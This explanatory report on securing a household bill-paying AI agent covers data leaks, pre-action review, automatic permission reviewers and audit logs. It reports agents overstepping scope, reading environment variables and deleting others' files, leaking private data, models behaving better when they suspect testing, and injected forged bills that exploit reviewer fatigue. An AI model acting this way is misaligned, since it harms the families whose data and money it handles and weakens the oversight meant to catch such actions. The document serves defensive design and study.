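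The favourable results are open to similar doubts, since a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left those runs out, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious overreaches, so suspicion expressed in its reasoning doesn't explain the improvement, though unexpressed suspicion still might.

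Better models will probably make fewer of the household agent's errors, especially those caused by careless reading. An agent that compares the insurer's bill with past payments would notice that the family pays monthly. But some facts don't appear in anything the agent can read. If one parent has already paid the plumber in cash, the bill is still marked unpaid and the bank records show no payment, so even a more capable model would wrongly conclude that the family owes the money unless it asked. The wrapper's author can supply some of the missing facts by having "bills" return the date and amount of the last payment to each biller, and a note field where the parents can record cash payments and disputes.

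## How do sensitive outputs leak after a permitted read?

More facts help the household agent judge a bill, but they also give it more to disclose. Suppose a parent uses the new note field to record that the family plans to drop its plumber. The agent reads the note while checking a bill, then repeats it in an email to the plumber, who is a saved contact. The rules for "bills" and "report" allow both steps. The note is a sensitive output, which is data that a permitted call returns and that would do harm if it reached the wrong reader.

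### Where a returned value goes

Suppose "transactions" returns a $240 payment to a cancer clinic. The result stays in the conversation, so if the family later asks for an email about the electricity bill, the model writes it with the clinic payment still in its context.

Unless the model runs on the family's own computer, the runtime also sends the conversation to the model's provider. *Claude Code can consume, transmit, and compromise your .env files* (2026) describes the same path for the configuration files where developers keep passwords and access keys. These files should hold only test keys, but many smaller services don't offer any, so the files often hold live ones.

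The runtime may also save the conversation to disk. According to *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* (2026), Claude Code keeps plain-text session files that include the contents of files it has read, and backup and cloud-sync programs can copy those session files elsewhere. An agent with long-term memory might also save a note that the family pays a clinic every month, and load it weeks later while planning a holiday budget.

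Secrets can leak when developers publish files that their coding agents use. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in published local settings files, which Claude Code uses to record the actions a developer has approved. Apiiro found another 1,160 in places such as shared settings, older versions of projects and saved agent conversations. Radware's *The New .env* found credentials in the instruction files that developers write for their agents. In two-thirds of the affected projects, the credential did not appear in any other documentation.

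Agents also publish material directly. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) describes a leak that affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. The agents posted the screenshots during code reviews, according to The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026). A screenshot taken to show one change to a page also captures the rest of it.

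The household wrapper doesn't control any of the steps that move data from the model's context to the saved files. An email sent with "report" does pass through the wrapper again, but the wrapper checks only that the recipient is a saved contact.

### Who receives what, and for which purpose

The family asks the agent to email last month's home-office costs to their accountant, who is a saved contact. The agent attaches the full list of transactions, including the clinic payment, and the wrapper has no rule against this. The accountant now knows that someone in the family may have cancer.

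The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004) explains what went wrong. It holds that information is private or public only relative to a setting, and that sharing it is proper when it follows the norms of the setting it came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient expects to reach a physician but not a bank's loan officer.

*PrivacyFlow* (2026) summarises the theory as describing a flow of information by five things: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", or the condition under which it is shared. In the household, the agent sends health information about Anna, one of the parents, to the accountant on the family's behalf. The transmission principle is that the accountant receives the family's data only for tax work. The wrapper's contact list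 covers only one of the five, the recipient.

Whether the same information should go to the same person can depend on the purpose. If the family claims a tax deduction for medical costs, the accountant needs the total and perhaps the receipts, but needs neither for calculating home-office costs. A filter that blocks medical words would stop a proper email in the first case and miss an improper one in the second if the clinic's name doesn't sound medical.

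The theory also treats Anna separately from the family. The wrapper has one owner, the household, and either parent can ask for a report. Anna may not want her partner to read about a counsellor she pays from the joint account, but the wrapper can't represent that wish.

### Do agents share only what a task needs?

Researchers have built several tests for such leaks. PrivacyLens (Shao et al., 2024) turned privacy norms into short stories and simulated records of an agent's work, then asked models questions about each case and had them take a single action. AgentDAM (Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) had agents complete whole tasks on realistic websites and tested whether they used private data unnecessarily. *PrivacyFlow* explains that AgentDAM puts the sensitive data in the task prompt and counts any use of it as a leak, whoever receives it. This scoring therefore cannot distinguish disclosure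 to a physician from disclosure to a loan officer.

*CI-Work* (2026) tests office agents on 125 situations. Each normally includes four entries the recipient needs and four sensitive ones. It measures how much of the needed information the agent conveys as well as how much sensitive information it leaks, because an agent that sent nothing would get a perfect privacy score. Agents leaked more when writing to people above them in the organisation than to people below them, and generally leaked less to outsiders than to colleagues. The household agent might therefore take more care with the accountant than with a relative.

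*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the recent tests, with 936 tasks across 11 simulated applications, including email, calendars, WhatsApp and PayPal. Each task has a contract, hidden from the agent, that lists which items the agent may share and which must not reach particular people. An item counts as protected only if a language model judged it private in each of three roles, ranging from a person who distrusts all data sharing to one who rarely minds it. Further checks compared each contract with the text of a privacy law or policy and confirmed that the agent could finish the task without the protected items.

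In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks the agent to email an engineering manager an update on job candidates. The coordinator wants the email to be complete and to use the source wording for anything affecting a candidate's standing. An agent running GPT-6 Astra copied a note into the email saying that one applicant had disclosed a 2017 misdemeanour during screening. The manager was entitled to know the applicant's hiring status and qualifications, but not the result of a background check.

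The agents completed between 93.8% and 99.3% of the tasks. The table shows how often at least one protected item reached someone who should not have had it.

| Agent software | Model | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-6 Astra | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 5 | 43.6% | 58.0% |
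| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-6 Astra | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Google ADK | Grok 4.6 | 87.3% | 95.1% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Grok 4.6 | 88.1% | 95.7% |
| OpenClaw | Kimi K3 | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Google ADK | Kimi K3 | 92.5% | 98.5% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93.7% | 97.5% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.4% | 98.2% |

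These rates are much higher than an owner should expect in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues had a model reword the requests to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing. They then kept only the tasks on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked something. The differences between agents are more informative than the rates, and they show that the software around a model also affects how often it leaks. Claude Opus 5's leak rate was 11 percentage points higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code.

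With Opus 5 in Claude Code, 46.0% of tasks leaked at least once in five runs. If each run had an independent 32.5% chance of a leak, the figure would have been about 86%, so the same tasks tended to leak repeatedly. An owner can therefore learn a lot by running the family's monthly report a few times on invented data and checking the output for leaks.

Agents protected familiar secrets best, leaking on average 17.1% of credit-card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, compared with 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. Some of the difference may reflect disagreement about what is private. A person who checked a sample of the contracts agreed with 94.3% of the protected items but thought hotel staff could properly receive some of a guest's preferences. An agent may handle a payment to a clinic less carefully than a medical record because the payment looks more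 like shopping history than like a diagnosis.

A cruder test gave a similar result. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports that Cyberhaven tested five models on simulated business tasks that let them publish material externally. The agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 tasks. Cyberhaven sells protection against such leaks, so it had a reason to choose tasks likely to produce them.

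### Two configuration files

In tests by Guo and colleagues, agents running Claude models or GPT-6 generally protected passwords better than everyday details such as preferences. Passwords can still leak when an agent reads more than it needs. In *'I leaked secrets'* (TechRadar, November 2026), Udinmwen describes a routine code review in which an AI coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file, so it read all of the computer's environment variables and leaked live passwords. Environment variables are named values that the operating system passes to each program it starts, and developers often store credentials in them.

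TechRadar tagged the article with the security company NordLayer and its AI Scout, so the account probably comes from a vendor. According to the headline, the assistant admitted the leak, but this is weak evidence of what happened because a model can write a plausible but inaccurate account of its actions.

This behavior is plausible, since agents in experiments by Yang and colleagues turned to administrator tools after an ordinary tool returned an error. Here, a failed read led to a much broader one. Removing the shell doesn't necessarily prevent such broad reads. Microsoft (2026) found that the file-reading tool in Claude Code's GitHub integration could open a system file that lists a process's environment variables, including the key for Anthropic's service. Anthropic has since blocked access to such files. A wrapper could instead offer a command that returns one named setting and never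 returns passwords.

*Phishing the agent*, from the identity company Okta, describes a test in which an agent told only to fill in an enquiry form on a mock pie shop's website put every password and key it held into the email field. The model was small and had little or no safety training, so the result is weak evidence of how current leading models would behave. But an agent that never receives credentials can't leak them this way, whichever model it uses.

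Sensitive data can also leak across two requests. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one. The file contains a private access key. When the user later asks the agent to publish the whole project on GitHub, the agent publishes the key too. The researchers saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku.

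Copying a file within the user's own folders is harmless, and publishing a project is what the user asked for. Adam and colleagues argue that the only fixed rules that can prevent the leak are blanket ones, such as cutting off the network, which users would soon disable. They propose analysing each tool's code to determine what it can do, then attaching a policy to each call. The user could still publish files, but not one containing a key. The analysis would also reveal tools that do more than their descriptions suggest, such as a file-writing tool that sends the size of each file to a metrics service.

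### What a wrapper can withhold

The household wrapper has an easier job, because its author knows what the family uses it for. For the home-office email, "transactions" currently returns this:

| Date | Payee | Payee's account | Reference | Amount | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | City Electric | 20418837 | Invoice 8812 | $130 | $3,870 |
| 5 March | Northside Cancer Clinic | 55170926 | Anna, visit 4 | $240 | $3,630 |
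| 9 March | Harbour Desks | 31906642 | Office desk | $180 | $3,450 |
| 12 March | Miller Plumbing | 77402215 | Kitchen tap | $210 | $3,240 |

A stricter version returns only what the accountant needs:

| Entry | Date | Category | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| k7 | 3 March | Electricity | $130 |
| q2 | 9 March | Office furniture | $180 |

To produce the second response, the wrapper needs a record that assigns each payee to a category, and a list of the categories and fields each purpose requires. A parent selects "home office" when starting the task, and the wrapper reads that purpose from the session. If the agent could name the purpose itself, it could ask for a broader one, as the agents in the hotel experiment asked for other hotels' data.

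Returning fewer fields is the most reliable remedy, since the clinic payment never reaches the model, its provider or any saved file. However, the parents have to categorise each new payee, and the wrapper has to leave out payments to that payee until they do. The agent also becomes less useful, because with only the second table it can't answer a follow-up question about the plumber or notice that the desk shop has charged the family twice under another name.

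For an agent with more varied tasks, a second model could choose the fields. *PrivacyFlow* describes a 2024 design for form-filling assistants. A supervisor model considers the sender, recipient, subject and context for each field, passes on only the fields it approves, and can ask the user about doubtful ones. The supervisor can misjudge too. *Loose Lips* notes that models often disclose information improperly while also sharing too little for the task.

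**Masking** keeps a field but hides its contents, or all but the last few digits of a number. It suits an agent that has to tell two accounts apart without knowing either number. ryanfren's *AgentCloak* documents an email wrapper that masks social security, card and account numbers, access keys and large dollar amounts before the agent reads a message. The wrapper recognises them by pattern and, according to its documentation, may miss some formats. It doesn't let agents open attachments, because a PDF or an image could carry sensitive text past the filters.

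Masking can also hide information the agent needs. By default, AgentCloak blocks bank statements and payment confirmations and masks amounts in the thousands of dollars. Those settings make sense for an agent that sorts newsletters, but the owner of a bill-paying agent would have to turn off several of these protections.

**References** let an agent use a value without reading it. In the second table, "k7" stands for the electricity payment. The agent can put "k7" in a report, and the wrapper fills in the details when it sends the email. "Pay" could accept a reference to a recorded biller, so the agent would never handle an account number. ryanfren uses the same idea for replies. The agent drafts the text, and the wrapper fills in the recipients from the email thread, so the agent never sees their addresses.

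However, an agent can't read the value behind a reference, so it can't tell if the wrapper attaches the wrong payment to "k7". References alone also don't prevent disclosure, since an agent that holds a reference to the clinic payment can still send it to the plumber.

**Tying recipients to classes of data** addresses that problem. The family might let the accountant receive tax-related entries, the landlord rent payments and each parent almost everything. When the agent calls "report", the wrapper looks up the class of each entry and refuses the email if the recipient isn't allowed to receive it. The rule works only for data that the wrapper inserts. If the agent has read about the clinic and can write free text, it can describe the payment in its own words, and the wrapper would have to recognise that description to block it. The family must also keep the list up to date. A fixed pairing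 of recipient and class also ignores purpose, so an accountant who needs medical costs for a deduction in April could receive them all year.

### Harmless fields that reveal a secret together

Suppose the wrapper's author leaves the balance in the stricter response because it seems harmless. The balance is $3,870 after the electricity payment and $3,450 after the desk purchase. The desk cost only $180 of that $420 difference, so a reader can work out that the family spent another $240 in between. The wrapper has hidden the clinic's name but revealed the amount and approximate date of the payment. If the same gap appears every month, a reader may guess that the family is paying for a course of treatment.

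References can reveal patterns too. If the wrapper numbered entries in order, a jump from 1 to 3 would show that it had left something out. If it used the same reference for the same payee each month, a reader could follow the payments to the clinic without knowing its name. New random references for each response prevent both problems, but then the agent can't use them to spot duplicate payments across months.

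Two emails that are each proper can also leak information when combined. The agent tells the accountant in one email that the family spent $760 in March. A week later, in an email sent for a different purpose, it lists the electricity, desk and plumbing payments, which total $520. The difference is again the $240 clinic payment, which neither email mentions. The scheduling assistant that Pandey and colleagues describe leaks information in a similar way.

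*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* names limits on aggregation as one of the two main gaps in current systems. A cap on how much data the agent can read would leave a reader with less to combine, but the inference in this example needs only four transactions. The wrapper could keep a record of everything it has sent to each recipient and test each new email against it, but that record would not include what the accountant has learned elsewhere, such as from a bank statement Anna handed over in person. Rounding the monthly total to the nearest $500 would hide the clinic payment, but an accountant usually needs exact figures.

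## What does review before an action catch, and what does it miss?

Review holds a proposed tool call until a person or a second model has checked it. This lets a reviewer apply knowledge that no rule in the wrapper covers. Anna, a parent, knows that her partner paid the plumber in cash and that the accountant has no reason to hear about the clinic. Review helps only if the right calls reach the reviewer and the reviewer is still reading them with some care.

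### Which calls to review

The simplest policy is to send every call to the reviewer. The parents would then be asked for approval each time the agent reads the bank history or lists the bills, as well as each time it makes a payment, and most requests would be for calls that change nothing.

Severity-based review covers only calls at or above a set level of possible harm. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated this by sending a reviewer every call to a tool they rated 8 or higher for severity, on a scale of 0 to 10. Writing a file scored 3, sending an email 5, deleting a file 7, and running shell commands or changing equipment settings 8 or 9. A single rating per tool is crude, because "pay" would score the same for the electricity bill as for $500 to a stranger. The household would do better to rate the payee and the amount too.

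Source-based review starts once the agent has read text that an outsider could have written. In the same simulation, the threshold then dropped from 8 to 3, so even writing a file needed approval. This targets injection and does less to catch the agent's own misjudgements, which can happen without any outside text. It also hardly reduces the number of payments that need review when an agent pays bills, since the agent has to read billers' messages before paying anyone. The household wrapper could instead track individual values and require approval only when an account number came from outside and isn't in the family's record.

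Review can miss harmful actions when it covers only some of what an agent does. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user, but the agent can edit files inside the project without review because the developer can inspect and reverse those edits later. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that 36.8% of the actions that changed something were such edits. When the expected command for deleting old files was missing, agents often achieved the same effect by editing the underlying records. On those clean-up tasks, 92.9% of the actions that should have been stopped went through.

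### What the reviewer has to see

An agent that asks for approval usually describes what it wants to do, and the description may be wrong. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested the effect of this with 15 language models as reviewers. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when ordinary code built the request from the exact call. In one test, the description left out an extra recipient of an email. All 15 models approved the email from the description but refused it when they saw both addresses.

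The fuller request also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless calls, mostly because the test emails had placeholder text where a real message would be. Without those refusals, the figure would have been 2%. No people took part, so the experiment didn't test how carefully a parent would read such a request, but even a careful parent can't catch a detail that the request omits.

European payment regulations require the payer to see the amount and the payee when authorising a remote payment, and a change to either cancels the authorisation. The household wrapper can work similarly by storing the exact call, showing it to the parent and running only the stored version. The payee and amount are enough to identify a payment, but the text of an email can also cause harm, so the parent has to see the whole email.

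The reviewer also needs to know where the values came from. Auto mode's reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this keeps out injected text and stops the agent from arguing for its own proposal. But if the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. A wrapper that tracks sources can avoid most of this trade-off by giving the reviewer its own label, such as "account number taken from a bill", without passing on the biller's message.

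Finally, the request should show which effects can't be undone. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide on agents' requests. They recommend making it clearer whether an action can be undone, and letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may have approved out of fatigue.

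### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

A high approval rate may mean that users approve requests without reading them, but the rate alone doesn't show this. If one request in 500 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of requests, and a person who never looks approves 100%. A user who approves 97% refuses 15 requests in 500, but may still approve the harmful one.

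The approval rate also depends on which requests reach the user. Claude Code's sandbox cut prompts by 84%. Suppose a user refuses 70 of 1,000 prompts, an approval rate of 93%. If the sandbox removed 840 prompts that this user would have approved, the rate would fall to 56%, although the user was no more careful than before.

Other figures give Anthropic's reading more support. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything, although they may often reject a plan just to improve it. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Experienced users automatically approve actions about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble, which does little to stop a payment that goes through in a second.

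### Studies that planted harmful requests

To measure what reviewers miss, researchers need requests they already know are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

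Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, at a steady rate. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and allowed 6 that testers had stopped. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. These limitations don't easily explain so large a gap, and the fall from 17% to 5% is direct evidence of fatigue.

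In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied people much more like the household's parents. The 113 participants did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, described in plain language. Seven of these, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

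Participants in one group decided on every action themselves. For a second group, a model approved 8 actions and sent the other 10, including all 7 oversteps, to the participant. Participants in a third group first set their own rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided | Participants | Oversteps blocked | Oversteps approved when asked |
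|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, on every action | 34 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model first, then the participant | 44 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The participant's own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The participants who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent asked. When it did, they approved most of the oversteps. All three groups reported feeling about equally in control.

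Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. In the group that decided on everything, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. About a third approved the bank access or the lounge pass. Participants also had no real money at stake. The study still suggests that a family shouldn't rely on "ask" for something it never wants. If the agent has no reason to email the landlord, the wrapper should block those emails.

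These participants blocked a much larger share of bad requests than Anthropic's testers did. They had far fewer prompts to read, and a lounge pass is easier to judge than a shell command. The studies differ in too many other ways to tell whether having fewer prompts or easier ones mattered more. The household can have both advantages, because its requests are few and concern payments and emails.

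### How well a second model reviews

Fixed rules in auto mode allow most actions, such as reading a file, without review. The rest go to a fast filter that gives a yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers the action again with written reasoning and makes the final decision. A blocked agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach.

In Anthropic's tests on real actions, the system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees and missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help. Because there were only 52 of these actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

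To see what these rates mean in practice, suppose that 20 of 10,000 actions are harmful, a number chosen only for illustration.

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | about 17 | about 40 |
| Allowed | about 3 | about 9,940 |

Most of the blocked actions are harmless, even though the false-block rate is tiny, because harmless actions are much more common. The fast filter alone would catch about 19 of the 20 harmful actions, but it would also block about 850 harmless ones. Adding the second stage avoids about 800 of those false blocks but misses two more harmful actions.

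In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic found no change to the model's instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good.

Many more out-of-scope actions get through when requests are vague. In Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, 81.0% of out-of-scope actions got through, including 70.3% of those that auto mode reviewed. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the different mix of tasks.

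Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks to test why this happens in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. The automatic reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets without saying whose files, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's.

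Of 143 such actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. The researchers then added one sentence to each request, for example stating whose files the agent could delete, and resubmitted the 132 actions.

| Reviewer in | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Harmless actions blocked, original request | Harmless actions blocked, scope stated |
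|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

A stronger reviewing model did not reduce misses in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer and the product treats a refusal as a block. The stronger model also blocked far more legitimate actions.

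The added sentences came from the test's own answer key, so they were more complete than an owner's instructions usually are. They also helped the three agents, none of which proposed an out-of-scope action when the researchers reran all 128 tasks with the scope stated. A parent would need only a few more seconds to write "Pay this month's unpaid bills, only to accounts on our record" than "pay the bills", and the longer instruction gives both the agent and the reviewer a limit to check payments against.

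Automatic review of injected calls is harder to assess. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time, so the reviewer had almost nothing left to catch. Willison (2026) would like more independent confirmation. Auto mode has been the default on most paid Claude Code plans since August, but Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

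### How repeated requests wear review down

An agent under an attacker's control can ask again after a refusal, so a reviewer who catches most harmful requests may still let one through. If each request had an independent 10% chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval would be 27% in three requests and 65% in ten.

Real requests aren't independent. A suspicious parent may look harder at the next one, and a request that one parent refuses on sight will probably fail again. Fatigue works the other way. Aljumaily and colleagues built it into a simulated reviewer, which catches a harmful call with probability

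h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ

where L is the average number of requests per harmless task and k counts earlier attempts and requests. The reviewer thus starts with a 90% catch rate at best. Routine requests lower it, and each repetition takes away another 7% of what remains. The table applies the formula to a series of harmful requests with no routine ones in between.

| Harmful requests | At least one approved, constant 10% miss rate | At least one approved, tiring reviewer |
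|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 41% |
| 10 | 65% | 99% |

Every number in the formula is an assumption, and the researchers tested no human reviewers. Anthropic's testers got worse over a session, as in the formula, but they started by catching about 17% of dangerous commands, not the formula's 90%. The simulation is more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting how often a family would make a mistake.

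The first arrangement had a reviewer and no monitor. When the model always obeyed the attacker and kept asking for approval, a severe action got through in every run. Removing reviewer fatigue reduced this only to 92.6% of runs. Automatically refusing requests after a set number per task helped much more.

| Requests allowed per task | Runs with a severe action | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
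| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| No cap | 100% | 99.5% |

Even with one request per task, about a sixth of the runs still included a severe action, so the researchers put the reviewer behind their strictest monitor, which permits only what the user's request calls for. Severity-based review then added nothing, because the monitor had already blocked every harmful call rated 8 or above. Source-based review cut the share of runs in which the attacker achieved something from 23.1% to 8.7%, by catching some of the false reports and misleading emails that the monitor can't detect. It made 0.57 requests per harmless task, compared with 0.31 for severity-based review. This benefit disappeared if the system failed to detect that the agent had read outside text, but the monitor's own limits still applied.

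Owners will probably have to cap approval requests themselves. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on requests within one run in any of the seven agent frameworks they could test. In five of them, the model could raise 20 requests in a single turn. Auto mode has a related limit. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it stops and hands the decisions to the user, so an agent that keeps trying blocked actions will eventually reach a person who may approve them.

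### Approval in the household

The family's wrapper can run "transactions" and "bills" without asking. It can also pay a recorded biller without asking if the account matches the record, the amount is close to what the family usually pays, and the family hasn't already paid that biller this month. It should ask before any other payment. These rules catch the forged plumber's bill, the insurer's $480 and the duplicate electricity payment. If the wrapper also asked before paying billers the family hasn't paid for a year, it would catch the retired Miller.

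Reports to the parents need no approval if the wrapper writes them from bank data. A parent should approve any report to someone else, after seeing the full text and any attached entries. With a dozen regular bills, the family might get two or three approval requests a month, few enough to read properly.

For the forged bill, the wrapper could send this to a parent's phone:

> **Pay $210.00 to a new account?**
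>
> **Name on the bill:** Miller Plumbing
>
> **Account to be paid:** ends in 4471. This is not the account on your record, which ends in 2215.
>
> **Source of the account number:** a message on a bill dated 2 April. Nobody in your family entered it.
>
> **Your instruction:** "Pay this month's bills" (Anna, 3 April)
>
> **Last payment to Miller Plumbing:** $210.00 on 12 March, to the account ending in 2215
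>
> **If you approve:** the money leaves at once, and you may not get it back.
>
> **To check:** call Miller Plumbing on the number you already have, not one from the bill.
>
> **Refuse** · **Refuse and block this bill** · **Approve this payment once**

The wrapper fills in every line of the request from the stored call and the family's records, and the agent contributes no text. The request leaves out the biller's explanation for the new account, which an attacker would have written to persuade the parent. The earlier payment of the same amount gives the parent a second reason for doubt. Blocking the bill stops the agent from raising it again every week, and approving it once doesn't add the new account to the record.

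After two approval requests in one task, the wrapper should block any further call that needs approval until a parent starts a new task. An attacker could use up both requests with forged bills and delay payment of a genuine bill, but a late fee usually costs less than paying a forged bill.

The parent still has to call the plumber to confirm the change of bank, because a plumber who really had changed banks would produce almost the same request. A parent who approves the request because the name looks familiar will send the $210 to whoever wrote the bill.

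## What should be logged, and what can the log show?

If a parent approves the forged plumber's bill, $210 leaves the account, and the family's next steps depend on what the wrapper recorded. An alert about a payment to a new account might prompt them to call the bank that evening, while it may still be able to stop the transfer. The session and bill numbers would let them end the task and remove the bill before the agent reads it again. To ask for the money back, they would need the bank's transaction number. To prevent a second loss, they would need to find out where the account number came from.

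A log can therefore help people notice harm, stop it, undo it and find its cause. Noticing and stopping harm depend on a person or program reading the entries as they arrive. Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), recommends combining logs with alerts about unusual behavior and a way to halt the agent. A rate limit can give the family more time to react, but if nobody opens the log until the end of the year, it will mostly help them find the cause.

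### What a useful record contains

Each record should start with the user's request, because the request connects the call to something a person asked for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems.

The record should also identify the agent and the session. It should include the versions of the model, the tool definitions and the wrapper's rules, since any of these may have changed by the time somebody investigates.

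The record must also include the tool and its exact arguments. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that a draft internet standard for agent identity lists seven minimum fields for a log, which include the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient. A household log that met only this minimum would show that the agent had made a payment, but not to whom.

The record should link each argument to its source. *Authorization Architectures* describes such links as the part of a log that takes the most resources to store and search in large systems. They take few resources in a wrapper with four commands, especially one that already tracks sources to block calls.

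The log should also record each policy decision, including refusals. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks agents' tool calls on a separate machine and logs every decision to allow or refuse one. Refused calls can be an early sign of an attack. If the household agent suddenly tries to pay $600 to a stranger, the wrapper will block the payment, but the parents should still find out what the agent had been reading.

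If a person approved the call, the component that asked for the approval should record it, not the agent. In a hypothetical example from Zhao, a company's agent emails a document to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no record of a confirmation for that email. The agent's entry alone can't establish that anyone authorised the email.

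Finally, the record needs to include the result or a fingerprint of it, also called a hash, which is a short value that a program computes from the data. The same data always produce the same fingerprint, and in practice any change produces a different one. If the wrapper logs only a fingerprint of the bank's reply, an investigator can later check whether a saved copy is genuine, and the log doesn't have to contain the family's bank history.

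This is the record for the forged bill if Anna approves the payment:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry and time | 1204, 3 April, 18:41:09 |
| User's request | "Pay this month's bills", Anna, 3 April, 18:02 |
| Agent and session | Household agent, session 88; versions of the model, tool definitions and rules |
| Tool | pay |
| Payee's name | Miller Plumbing |
| Payee's account | 60934471 |
| Amount | $210.00 |
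| Source of the name | Bill 31, biller's name |
| Source of the account number | Bill 31, biller's message; differs from the family's record, which ends in 2215 |
| Source of the amount | Bill 31, amount due |
| Policy decision | Ask a parent, because the account is not on record |
| Approval | Approved once from Anna's phone at 18:41:07, for the call with fingerprint 5e1c… |
| Result | Paid; bank transaction 7730162 |
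| Fingerprint of the bank's full reply | a93f… |
| Fingerprint of the previous entry | c07d… |

This record shows the family that the account number came from the biller's message, that the wrapper detected the difference, and that the payment was approved from Anna's phone anyway. Because the approval includes the fingerprint of the call, changing the account number after she pressed the button would have left a mismatch. The record can't show whether Anna read the warning.

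### When an attack looks like an authorised call

Most logs contain much less than this. Anthropic warned in May 2026 that once injected text has steered an agent into sending data out, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call", so there is nothing to find afterwards. The company therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, even though this adds delay and misses some attacks.

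The problem is easy to see when the forged payment is set beside the family's genuine payment to the plumber in March.

| Field | 12 March, genuine bill | 3 April, forged bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | pay | pay |
| Payee's name | Miller Plumbing | Miller Plumbing |
| Amount | $210.00 | $210.00 |
| Result | Paid | Paid |
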